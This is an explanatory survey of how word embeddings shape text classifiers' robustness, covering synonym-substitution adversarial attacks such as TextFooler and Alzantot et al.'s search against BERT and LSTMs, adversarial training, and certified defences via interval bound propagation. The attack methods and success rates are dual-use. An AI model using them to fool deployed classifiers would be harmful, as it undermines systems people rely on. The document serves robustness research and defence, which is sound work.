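# How the choice of word embeddings affects the robustness and the explanations of text classifiers

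## How words become the vectors a classifier reads

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label a film review positive or negative, sort a news item by topic, or mark a question as being about a person, a place or a number. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, functions with many parameters that training fits to labelled examples. A neural network computes on real numbers, so it cannot process the word "good" as a string of letters. A word embedding gives each word a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and the network receives only these vectors.

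The choice of embedding affects both the classifier's robustness, meaning how consistent its predictions are under small changes of wording, and any explanation of which words a prediction depended on. Two words with nearly the same vector give the network nearly the same input, whatever they mean. Replacing a word with a synonym whose vector is distant changes the input a lot, though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

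### The embedding as a lookup table

An embedding is a table of word vectors. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert et al., 2011) describes it formally as a matrix. Each word in a finite dictionary has an index that selects one column of the matrix, and that column is the word's vector. Words with adjacent indices need not have anything in common, so the index itself carries almost no information, and anything the network can use about a word has to be in its vector.

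A word embedding is a function E: V → ℝᵈ that maps each word in the vocabulary V to a vector of d real numbers, and ℝᵈ is called the embedding space. (An embedding can also map a whole sentence to a single vector.) A text t with words w₁, …, wₗ becomes the sequence E(w₁), …, E(wₗ), which is a list of l·d numbers, or one point in ℝ^(l·d). *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) uses this setup for texts of a fixed length, padding shorter texts with filler tokens.

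These spaces can have thousands of dimensions. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) considered up to 25 words of each sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is drawn from film reviews, and up to 100 words of each IMDB film review. With 50 coordinates per word, texts of 25 and 100 words are points in spaces of 1,250 and 5,000 dimensions.

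The rest of the classifier is a network N, which takes such a point and returns one score for each category c. The prediction is the category with the highest score:

prediction(t) = arg max over c of N_c(E(t))

A classifier with two categories can use a single score that is positive for one and negative for the other. The decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction switches.

N assigns a category to every point of ℝ^(l·d), but only finitely many of those points represent texts. One of the tables that La Malfa, Wu and colleagues used, a 50-dimensional version of the ready-made GloVe vectors, has 400,003 entries, so only 400,003 points in that 50-dimensional space represent words. Replacing a word moves the text from one isolated point to another. The network also makes predictions for the points in between, although its training included no examples there.

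The table also determines which words the classifier can read. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used a set of film-review sentences containing 16,185 different words. The ready-made vectors covered 14,838 of them, and Kim gave the rest random vectors.

### Where the vectors come from

Distributional embeddings come from large amounts of unlabelled text. They rest on the distributional hypothesis, which *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) traces to Harris and Firth, two linguists of the 1950s: words with similar distributions have related meanings. One family of methods, word2vec, makes a prediction exercise of this. In its skip-gram version, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended, training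 goes through a corpus word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words up to c places to either side. The model gives a neighbour o of a word i the probability

p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(v′ₖ · vᵢ)

where k runs over the whole vocabulary, and every word has one vector v for its role as the centre and another, v′, for its role as a neighbour. Training maximises the average logarithm of this probability over the corpus. Two words with the same neighbours need large dot products with the same v′ vectors, so training turns their own vectors in similar directions. The sum has between 100,000 and 10 million terms, which makes it too expensive to compute at every step. Mikolov and colleagues therefore also trained on an easier task, telling a true neighbour from a handful of random words. GloVe starts from counts instead. It tabulates how often each pair of words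 occurs close together and fits the vectors to that table. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, rebuilt the vectors from 11.9 billion tokens of encyclopedia and newswire text, with a window of ten words, and obtained entries for 1,291,146 words, among them "covid", which the 2014 edition lacked.

Task-trained embeddings need no such corpus. The table starts out as random numbers, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the classifier, using the task's labels. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each parameter, including each entry of the table, would change the error. Training moves a word's vector only as far as this reduces errors, so two words that both signal a good review may end up close together even if they have little else in common. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, who trained such vectors with the software library Keras, describe them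 as capturing the emotional polarity of words rather than their full meaning. Vectors trained on a few thousand labelled sentences also capture less about words than vectors trained on billions of unlabelled ones. On a two-way sentiment task with 9,613 sentences, Kim reached 82.7% accuracy starting from random vectors, 86.8% with word2vec vectors held fixed, and 87.2% with word2vec vectors adjusted further during training. This last procedure, called fine-tuning, produces a mixture of the two kinds of embedding.

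A contextual model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, whereas a lookup table has one entry for "bank" whether the sentence is about rivers or money. ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), starts with a vector for each token that doesn't depend on the surrounding words. It passes these vectors through several layers of a recurrent network (one that processes a sentence word by word), once forwards and once backwards, and combines the internal states into the final vectors. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that in ELMo and two later models, BERT and GPT-2, a single static vector explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, still start from a lookup table, which is a learned matrix with one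 vector per token (*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, 2026). For such a model, E can stand for that matrix and N for all the layers above it.

Static tables are also still in use. Carlson and colleagues say they remain valuable in low-resource settings, in models that need little computation, and in work on interpretability.

### Why "good" and "bad" can be neighbours

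A method that places words by their contexts has trouble with opposites. Nearly any context that fits "good", such as "the movie was ...", also fits "bad". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* gives the example of "formal", for which distributional models tend to return both "conventional" and "informal" as related words, without sufficiently separating the synonym from the antonym.

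Kim compared word vectors before and after fine-tuning on sentiment labels, listing each word's four nearest neighbours by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way). In the original word2vec vectors, the nearest neighbours of "bad" were "good", "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy", in that order, and those of "good" were "great", "bad", "terrific" and "decent". After fine-tuning, neither word was among the other's four nearest. The neighbours of "bad" were now "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid", and those of "good" were "nice", "decent", "solid" and "terrific". Fine-tuning had moved the two words apart, which is also the aim of counter-fitting, a later adjustment that moves synonyms together and antonyms apart.

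Opposites also appear in the same sentence unusually often. In *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) searched 17.7 million sentences of American English for pairs of related words and scored how far each pair's joint appearances exceeded chance. Adjectives with opposite meanings scored 2,309 on average, compared with 120 for synonymous adjectives. The study did not examine vectors, and appearing together is not the same as being interchangeable. But two words in the same sentence share much of that sentence as context, so appearing together probably also makes the vectors of opposites more similar.

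Word vectors can still encode the opposition between antonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, note that antonyms have similar static and contextual vectors, but show that a simple linear classifier can identify them. They gave language models short sentences naming two words and trained the classifier on the models' internal vectors to predict how the words were related. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it recognised antonyms with 91% accuracy on average across the layers, and synonyms with 72%. Antonyms were the easiest relation to recognise in all three models they tested.

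Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" can have vectors that lie close together yet differ clearly, probably because their opposition lies along a single direction and they are similar in most other respects. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) examines the directions that antonym pairs such as "kind" and "cruel" define in the embedding matrices of large language models. It reports that the positions of other words along these directions correlate highly with human ratings. A sentiment classifier should react strongly to differences along the direction that separates positive from negative words, and weakly to other differences. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can therefore change its prediction when a word's vector moves a very short distance.

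### Distances, perturbation sets and explanations

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong, although it differs from a correctly classified input only by a change too slight to matter to a person. In images, the change is typically a slight shift in pixel brightness. Words are discrete, so work on text needs another definition of a small change. One option is to replace a word with a synonym, and another is to move the word's vector a short distance. These definitions agree only to the extent that the embedding places synonyms close together.

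"Short" depends on the measure. For two vectors x and y:

- the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²;
- the L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, max |xᵢ − yᵢ|;
- cosine similarity is x · y divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ignores how long the vectors are.

L2 and L∞ distances also depend on the scale of the embedding table. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues found that, before rescaling, the largest L2 distance between two words was 21.15 in a 25-dimensional GloVe table built from Twitter and 0.612 in a 100-dimensional task-trained table. A distance of 0.5 is about 2% of the maximum in the first table and 82% in the second. They therefore rescaled every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 before comparing classifiers.

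A robustness test checks whether a classifier's prediction stays the same when each word's vector is replaced by any vector from a set chosen for that word, called its perturbation set. The simplest perturbation set is a ball, which contains all vectors within a distance ε of the original. In two dimensions, an L2 ball is a disc and an L∞ ball is a square. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues point out that the ball was borrowed from computer vision, and that researchers on text later turned to sets built from actual replacement words. These sets enclose the vectors of the permitted replacements, for instance the k words nearest to the original. The convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of those vectors, is the smallest convex set that contains them. The box is the smallest rectangle with sides parallel to the axes that contains them.

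An enclosure is useful because there are too many combinations of words to test one by one. If each of 25 words can stay or be replaced by any of ten others, there are more than 10²⁶ possible texts. A proof that covers the whole enclosure covers all of them. The box always contains the hull, so a proof for the box also holds for the hull, and the box is easier to work with because it is defined by one interval per coordinate. However, the box can also include points outside the hull, and a classifier can fail at points in the box that are far from every permitted word.

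Explanations start from the same vectors. A local explanation accounts only for the classifier's prediction on one text. It either gives each word an attribution, which is a number for the word's contribution, or identifies a subset of the words that is enough to produce the prediction. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, generates random variations of the text and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the results around the original text and uses that model's weights as the attributions.

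### Two embeddings of three words

An invented two-dimensional example shows how a classifier's behavior depends on the embedding. Embeddings A and B both contain the words "good", "great" and "bad", and each embedding gives a word coordinates (x₁, x₂). The classifier on A scores a word as x₂ − 0.05, and the classifier on B scores it as x₁. A positive score means a positive label.

| Word | Vector in A | Score in A | Vector in B | Score in B |
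|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.15 | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| great | (1.3, 0.6) | 0.55 | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| bad | (0.9, −0.1) | −0.15 | (−1.0, 0.2) | −1.0 |

Both classifiers label all three words correctly, so their accuracy on these words is the same, but the distances between the words differ. In A, "bad" is the nearest neighbour of "good", at an L2 distance of √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, and "great" is 0.50 away. In B, "great" is 0.2 away from "good" and "bad" is 2.0 away. A resembles a distributional embedding, in which the words have mostly similar positions and differ in sentiment along one axis, and B resembles a task-trained embedding.

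Whether "great" or "bad" is closer to "good" in A depends on the measure. Cosine similarity puts "great" (0.97) ahead of "bad" (0.95), because the vector for "great" is longer than the one for "good" but points in nearly the same direction. A search for replacements would therefore return the synonym first if it used cosine similarity and the antonym first if it used L2 distance.

In A the decision boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0.05, and "good" lies 0.15 above it. In B the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, and "good" lies 1.0 away from it. This difference could be due only to scale, so it is better to compare these distances with the distances between words. In B a ball around "good" with a radius of 0.2 reaches "great", and it could be almost five times as wide before any point in it changed label. In A the ball needs a radius of 0.50 to reach "great", so any ball that includes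 the synonym also crosses the boundary and contains "bad".

A looks much better if the replacements come from a thesaurus. Suppose that "great" is the only permitted replacement for "good". The convex hull is then the line segment between the two vectors, and the box is the rectangle with x₁ from 1.0 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The score in A is at least 0.15 everywhere in both. The embedding and the classifier are the same as before, so the improvement comes only from changing the perturbation set.

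Proofs over the hull and the box can also give different results. Suppose A has a different classifier, with the score x₂ − x₁ + 0.9. It labels the three words as before, scoring "good" 0.1, "great" 0.2 and "bad" −0.1. Every point on the segment from "good" to "great" scores at least 0.1, so a proof over the hull succeeds. But the lower right corner of the box, (1.3, 0.2), scores −0.2, so a proof over the box fails, even though that corner is not the vector of any word.

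## Replacing words by their neighbours in the embedding space

To test whether a classifier withstands changes in wording, a researcher needs a list of acceptable replacements for every word. An embedding can supply this list automatically if a word's nearest neighbours count as its synonyms. In a distributional embedding, the list for "good" would include "bad", so the best-known of these tests use counter-fitted vectors.

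### How counter-fitting moves the vectors

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, start from a finished table of vectors, a list S of synonym pairs and a list A of antonym pairs. They measure the distance between two vectors as d = 1 − cosine similarity, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Training then looks for new vectors v′ that minimise the sum of three costs:

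- Antonym repel: Σ max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′_w)) over the pairs in A. An antonym pair adds to the cost until its vectors are at right angles.
- Synonym attract: Σ d(v′ᵤ, v′_w) over the pairs in S. A synonym pair adds to the cost until its vectors point the same way.
- Vector space preservation: Σ max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)) over all words i and their original neighbours j, meaning the words within a distance of 0.2. A pair adds to the cost if it ends up further apart than it began. Moving closer together costs nothing.

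In embedding A from the three-word example, "good" and "bad" are about 0.05 apart, so the pair adds 0.95 to the first loss. "Good" and "great" add 0.03 to the second. Both losses would fall to zero if "great" pointed in the same direction as "good" and "bad" were at a right angle to them. The third loss extends the effect to words on neither list, because when a word moves, its old neighbours tend to move with it.

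Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms of the objective function equal weight. They took 31,828 synonym pairs from the Paraphrase Database, a large automatically built collection, and 12,802 antonym pairs from that database and from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English word senses. The vocabulary had 76,427 words, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Before the procedure, the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among them, but "afford" is a poor replacement for "expensive".

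SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning alone. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram vectors, which had already been trained on paraphrases, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. The average human annotator reaches 0.78. GloVe gained more from antonyms than from synonyms, reaching 0.52 with only WordNet's antonyms and 0.46 with only the synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues also examined 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had ranked badly wrong. Counter-fitting corrected eight, five of which were on neither the synonym list nor the antonym list. However, a good correlation over a whole list of pairs does not guarantee that a word's nearest neighbours can replace it in a sentence.

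### Neighbours as permitted replacements

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) used counter-fitted GloVe vectors to test a sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews. For each word, they took the eight nearest neighbours, dropped any at an L2 distance of more than 0.5, and kept the four that a language model rated as fitting the context best. They then searched through these candidates for a version of the review that the classifier got wrong, changing at most 20% of the words. The search had a success rate of 97% on 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. The classifier labelled one negative review as positive after the search replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters".

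*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which takes candidate replacements from a word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7. Two filters then remove candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's embedding too much. Jin and colleagues call the unfiltered neighbours noisy. In a sentence about computer-animated faces that are "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the sentence-embedding filter and with "diction" when it did not.

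Replacing words lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp business reviews, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews. A recurrent network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB, with only 5.1% of the words changed.

In both studies, the neighbours came from a different embedding from the classifier's own. The recurrent networks used ordinary GloVe vectors, and BERT has its own embedding table. The neighbours' embedding therefore determined which replacements counted as small changes, while the classifier's embedding determined how far each replacement moved its input. Two words that are close in the counter-fitted embedding can be far apart in the classifier's. The same list of replacements can therefore be used to compare classifiers with quite different embeddings. A classifier can also use counter-fitted vectors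 directly, which may change its maximal safe radius. When a search finds no harmful combination of replacements, one may still exist unless a proof covers every combination.

### Whether the replacements keep the meaning

Both teams asked people to check their altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement between the labels people gave to original and altered MR sentences. Their judges also rated the similarity of the pairs at 0.91, where 1 means similar and 0 means dissimilar.

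Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected to asking people whether two passages are similar, because people tend to say yes if the passages share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. They instead highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues' method averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

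In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate, on a seven-point scale, whether single replacements preserved the meaning in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% of replacements from WordNet. The figures were 7% and 3% for two methods that took their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. A text with several replacements keeps its meaning only if all of them do, so if each has a 24% chance, the chance is about 6% for two replacements and about 1% for three. Averaging over the number of words that TextFooler actually changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that around 4% of its successful rewrites were valid. The calculation wrongly treats the replacements as independent, but Hauser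 and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate too high.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news items. On average, WordNet listed 0.22 of the 30 as synonyms in the sense the sentence required and 1.01 as synonyms in some other sense. Another 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 or so were neither synonyms nor forms of the word. Candidates from masked language models included even fewer synonyms in the right sense, at most 0.14. The counter-fitted lists contained no antonyms, but this is a weak test because Chiang and Lee identified antonyms using WordNet, and counter-fitting had already used WordNet's antonyms to push words apart. WordNet also omits many words that would be acceptable in a particular sentence,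 so the counts probably understate how many neighbours are usable, though hardly by enough to make most of them synonyms.

Readers often notice the changes, too. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) describes a survey in which 378 people assessed over 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by one of nine replacement methods. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

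*Elephant in the Room* (2020), a human evaluation of several methods, found that altered texts often failed to preserve the original label properly. In the "baffling" film example, the classifier switched from positive to negative, and a person might well do the same. This weakens a possible defence of the original tests, which is that a sentiment classifier needs only the sentiment. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly negative, and the classifier should then still label it negative. On this view, the 92% agreement on labels matters more than the rating of 3.28.

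### How the distance threshold changes the result

Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set stricter limits. They showed people pairs of words with different cosine similarities and set the minimum at 0.9. For whole passages, they required a similarity of at least 0.98 between sentence vectors, and they added a grammar checker. They kept TextFooler's search the same and ran it against BERT again.

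| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict limits without the word-vector limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict limits without the sentence-vector limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

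The classifiers were the same throughout, so the fall of more than 70 percentage points in success rate came entirely from the stricter definition of an acceptable replacement. The limit on word vectors mattered most. Removing it while keeping the other strict limits returned the success rate on IMDB to its old level.

Hauser and colleagues obtained a similar effect by adding a minimum cosine similarity between counter-fitted embeddings to methods that had no such limit. On news items, a minimum of 0.5 cut the success rate of WordNet replacements from 65% to 16%, and that of one masked-language-model method from 79% to 21%. People were also more likely to accept replacements with a higher cosine similarity, so the distance does carry information about meaning. But Hauser and colleagues consider 0.9 too strict, because it rules out replacements that people had accepted at lower similarities.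 Success rates under strict limits may therefore miss some genuine failures, while those under the original limits include many false ones.

The published limits on the distance between a word and its replacement are difficult to compare. For vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so Alzantot and colleagues' limit of 0.5 on the L2 distance corresponds to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.875. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements their method, applies 0.5 to the squared distance, which corresponds to a minimum of 0.75, the figure that Morris and colleagues also give. For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues state a minimum of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both give 0.5. Such settings may explain part of the difference between two published success rates. When Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same limits,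 Alzantot and colleagues' search did slightly better than TextFooler's, although the originally published success rates were higher for TextFooler.

Researchers continue to use these replacements on newer classifiers. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler to transformers, again selecting candidate words by the cosine similarity between word vectors. Its success rate is a share of all test texts, including those that the classifier had misclassified before the attack. The rate therefore cannot exceed 90% against a classifier with 90% accuracy, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' rate can reach 100% because it counts only correctly classified texts. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses an evolutionary search like that of Alzantot and colleagues, and aims to replace as few words as possible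 with synonyms.

### Training on the replacements

If a classifier fails on reworded texts, an obvious remedy is to add such texts to its training data with their original labels. In early attempts, neither Alzantot and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues saw a gain in robustness, but Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on altered MR sentences from 11.5% to 18.7%.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, reduced the computation the procedure needs and compared two sources of replacements. Their method A2T considers a word's 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The variant A2T-MLM considers 20 suggestions from BERT's masked language model and sets no minimum similarity between word vectors. In both, a replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word, the altered text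 must have a sentence vector similar to the original's, and at most 10% of the words may change. After one ordinary pass through the training data, Yoo and Qi ran three more, and before each of these they generated new altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set.

The table gives their results for BERT. The three middle columns are success rates, so lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Embedding neighbours | Masked-model words | TextFooler | LIME score |
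|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 93.97% | 42.9% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 7.78 |
| IMDB, A2T | 94.49% | 12.7% | 61.7% | 66.0% | 10.74 |
| IMDB, A2T-MLM | 93.05% | 34.5% | 48.3% | 88.2% | 9.12 |
| MR, ordinary | 85.40% | 20.9% | 37.7% | 91.6% | 33.43 |
| MR, A2T | 85.61% | 13.2% | 33.2% | 90.6% | 34.25 |
| MR, A2T-MLM | 83.80% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 89.0% | 32.17 |
| Yelp, ordinary | 96.34% | 25.4% | 47.1% | 55.9% | 12.78 |
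| Yelp, A2T | 96.68% | 11.5% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 13.18 |
| Yelp, A2T-MLM | 95.85% | 21.0% | 27.9% | 67.7% | 11.14 |

A2T slightly improved accuracy on all three sentiment datasets, while A2T-MLM reduced it. RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind as BERT, showed the same pattern. This is probably because a masked language model proposes words that fit the gap, whether or not they preserve the meaning. If "good" becomes "bad" and the label stays positive, the classifier learns from a mislabelled example.

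Each variant protected best against its own kind of replacement and gave some protection against the other. Protection against TextFooler, which has looser limits, was much less reliable. A2T lowered TextFooler's success rate by 19 points on IMDB but by only one point on MR, and on Yelp the rate rose by two points. Evidently, training on close neighbours generally does little to protect against more distant ones. Yoo and Qi also compared the vectors BERT computes for whole texts. After A2T training, the vectors of an original text and its altered version were closer together on average for all six kinds of replacement they tried. Training on neighbours from one embedding had thus changed the distances inside the classifier.

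The LIME score measures whether the words that LIME ranks highest affect the prediction. Yoo and Qi deleted the top word, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and averaged the drop in the classifier's confidence in its label. A larger drop gives a higher score, which they take to mean better interpretability. A2T had the highest score of the three on every dataset, for both BERT and RoBERTa, but most of the gains were small. The score also depends on how sensitive the classifier is to missing words, so a classifier that is robust to deletions will score low even if its explanations are accurate. RoBERTa's scores were all between −1.13 and 0.45. A BERT model trained on machine-translated paraphrases of MR scored 0.39, compared with 33.43 after ordinary training, although its accuracy was almost the same. Given differences this large, a gain of less than one point on MR or Yelp is weak evidence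 that A2T makes a classifier easier to explain.

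## Proving that synonym replacements cannot change the prediction

Searches such as TextFooler leave most combinations of synonyms untried, and there are usually far too many to check them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word at most eight replacements, taken from its counter-fitted neighbours. Even so, the median IMDB review had 10³¹ permitted versions, and one review had 10²⁷¹.

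Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how many failures a search can miss. They used single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which are short enough to test every altered version. With up to three typing errors, a sentence had at most 1,436,026 versions. One classifier, trained on altered sentences, had an accuracy of 74.9% against HotFlip, a search that uses the classifier's gradients to choose each change, but only 25.8% when they tested every version. With synonyms there were far fewer versions, and the gap was small (76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% when every version was tested), but testing every version still found failures that HotFlip had missed. In one, a positive sentence about the kind of romp "that hollywood too rarely provides" was classified as negative when "gives"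 replaced "provides".

If all synonyms had the same vector, replacing one with another could not change the prediction, but this destroys too much information. If "great" is a neighbour of "good" and "fine" is a neighbour of "great", all three words need the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that such chains would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 71.3% on IMDB with this grouping, compared with 87% to 89% for ordinary classifiers.

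### Carrying a box through the network

Interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision, covers all the versions at once. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it:

- Input: for each coordinate, take the lowest and highest values among the classifier's own vectors for the word and its permitted replacements. These intervals form the word's box.
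- Linear layer: a unit computes z = a · x + b, where x lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u. Then z lies between μ − r and μ + r, where μ = a · (ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a| · (u − ℓ)/2. Here |a| is the vector a with its minus signs removed.
- ReLU: this function returns max(0, z), which never falls as z rises. An interval from p to q therefore becomes the interval from max(0, p) to max(0, q).

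The method repeats the last two steps until it reaches the scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct category is above the highest possible score of every other category, this is a certificate that no combination of replacements can change the prediction. Jia and colleagues also derived rules for multiplication and softmax, which extended the method to LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and attention layers.

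In embedding A, the box around "good" and "great" runs from 1.0 to 1.3 in x₁ and from 0.2 to 0.6 in x₂. For the score x₂ − 0.05, μ is 0.35 and r is 0.2, so the score lies between 0.15 and 0.55. The certificate holds because the whole range is positive. If the list also includes "bad", at (0.9, −0.1), the lower end of x₂ drops to −0.1 and the lowest score to −0.15. The certificate then correctly fails, since "bad" itself scores −0.15.

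A certificate can also fail when every permitted word gets the right label, as the earlier comparison of hull and box showed. Another example is the score x₂ − 0.18x₁, which is 0.02 for "good", 0.37 for "great" and at least 0.02 throughout their hull. But μ is 0.193 and r is 0.227, so the lowest score in the box, μ − r, is about −0.03, again at the corner (1.3, 0.2).

Further layers can make the bounds looser, because the intervals don't capture how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose two units both return x₁, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but both units have the interval 1.0 to 1.3, so the calculated interval for the result is −0.3 to 0.3. Such errors can accumulate over the many steps of a recurrent network.

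### Transforming the vectors before forming the box

Jia and colleagues passed each word's 300-dimensional GloVe vector through a linear layer and a ReLU, then formed the box around the results rather than around the original vectors. They trained the linear layer's weights with the rest of the classifier. Forming the box after these layers is valid as long as the network has not yet combined information from different words.

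The order matters because a box fits some arrangements of points more tightly than others. Suppose the added layer computes z = x₂ − 0.18x₁ and the classifier's final score is ReLU(z) − 0.01. If we calculate z for each word before drawing the box, we get 0.02 and 0.37, so the score is at least 0.01 and the certificate holds. If we draw the box first, z ranges from −0.03 to 0.42. The ReLU raises the lower end to 0, so the lower bound on the score is −0.01 and the certificate fails. The classifier and its predictions are the same in both cases.

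Training can also choose a transformation that suits the boxes. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the loss

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1 and the bound comes from interval propagation. They began with boxes shrunk to single points and enlarged them gradually. Using full-size boxes from the start cost the convolutional network (CNN) about five percentage points of certified accuracy, which is the share of texts with both a correct prediction and a certificate.

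After this training, the transformed vectors had narrower boxes than the GloVe vectors, relative to the spread of each coordinate, for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training. When Jia and colleagues left out the added layer or formed the boxes before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. When they formed the boxes after the layer, accuracy reached 72.5%. The GloVe vectors were the same each time, so the gain came from adapting the embedding to the proof.

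### What certified training achieves

Jia and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on IMDB and inference classifiers on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The inference classifiers decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and Jia and colleagues allowed word replacements only in the second sentence. For comparison, they trained the same networks normally and with data augmentation, which added four randomly reworded copies of each training text.

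The first figure in each cell is the accuracy under a version of Alzantot and colleagues' search, and the second is the certified accuracy, both in percent. The true share of texts that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted combination of synonym replacements lies between the two.

| Dataset and classifier | Normal training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
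| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

After certified training, accuracy under the search and proven accuracy are almost equal, so there is little doubt about how robust these classifiers are to the listed replacements. Classifiers trained with data augmentation are harder to judge. On SNLI they do nearly as well under the search, but the proof fails for almost every text, either because a better search would find replacements that change the prediction or because the bounds are loose.

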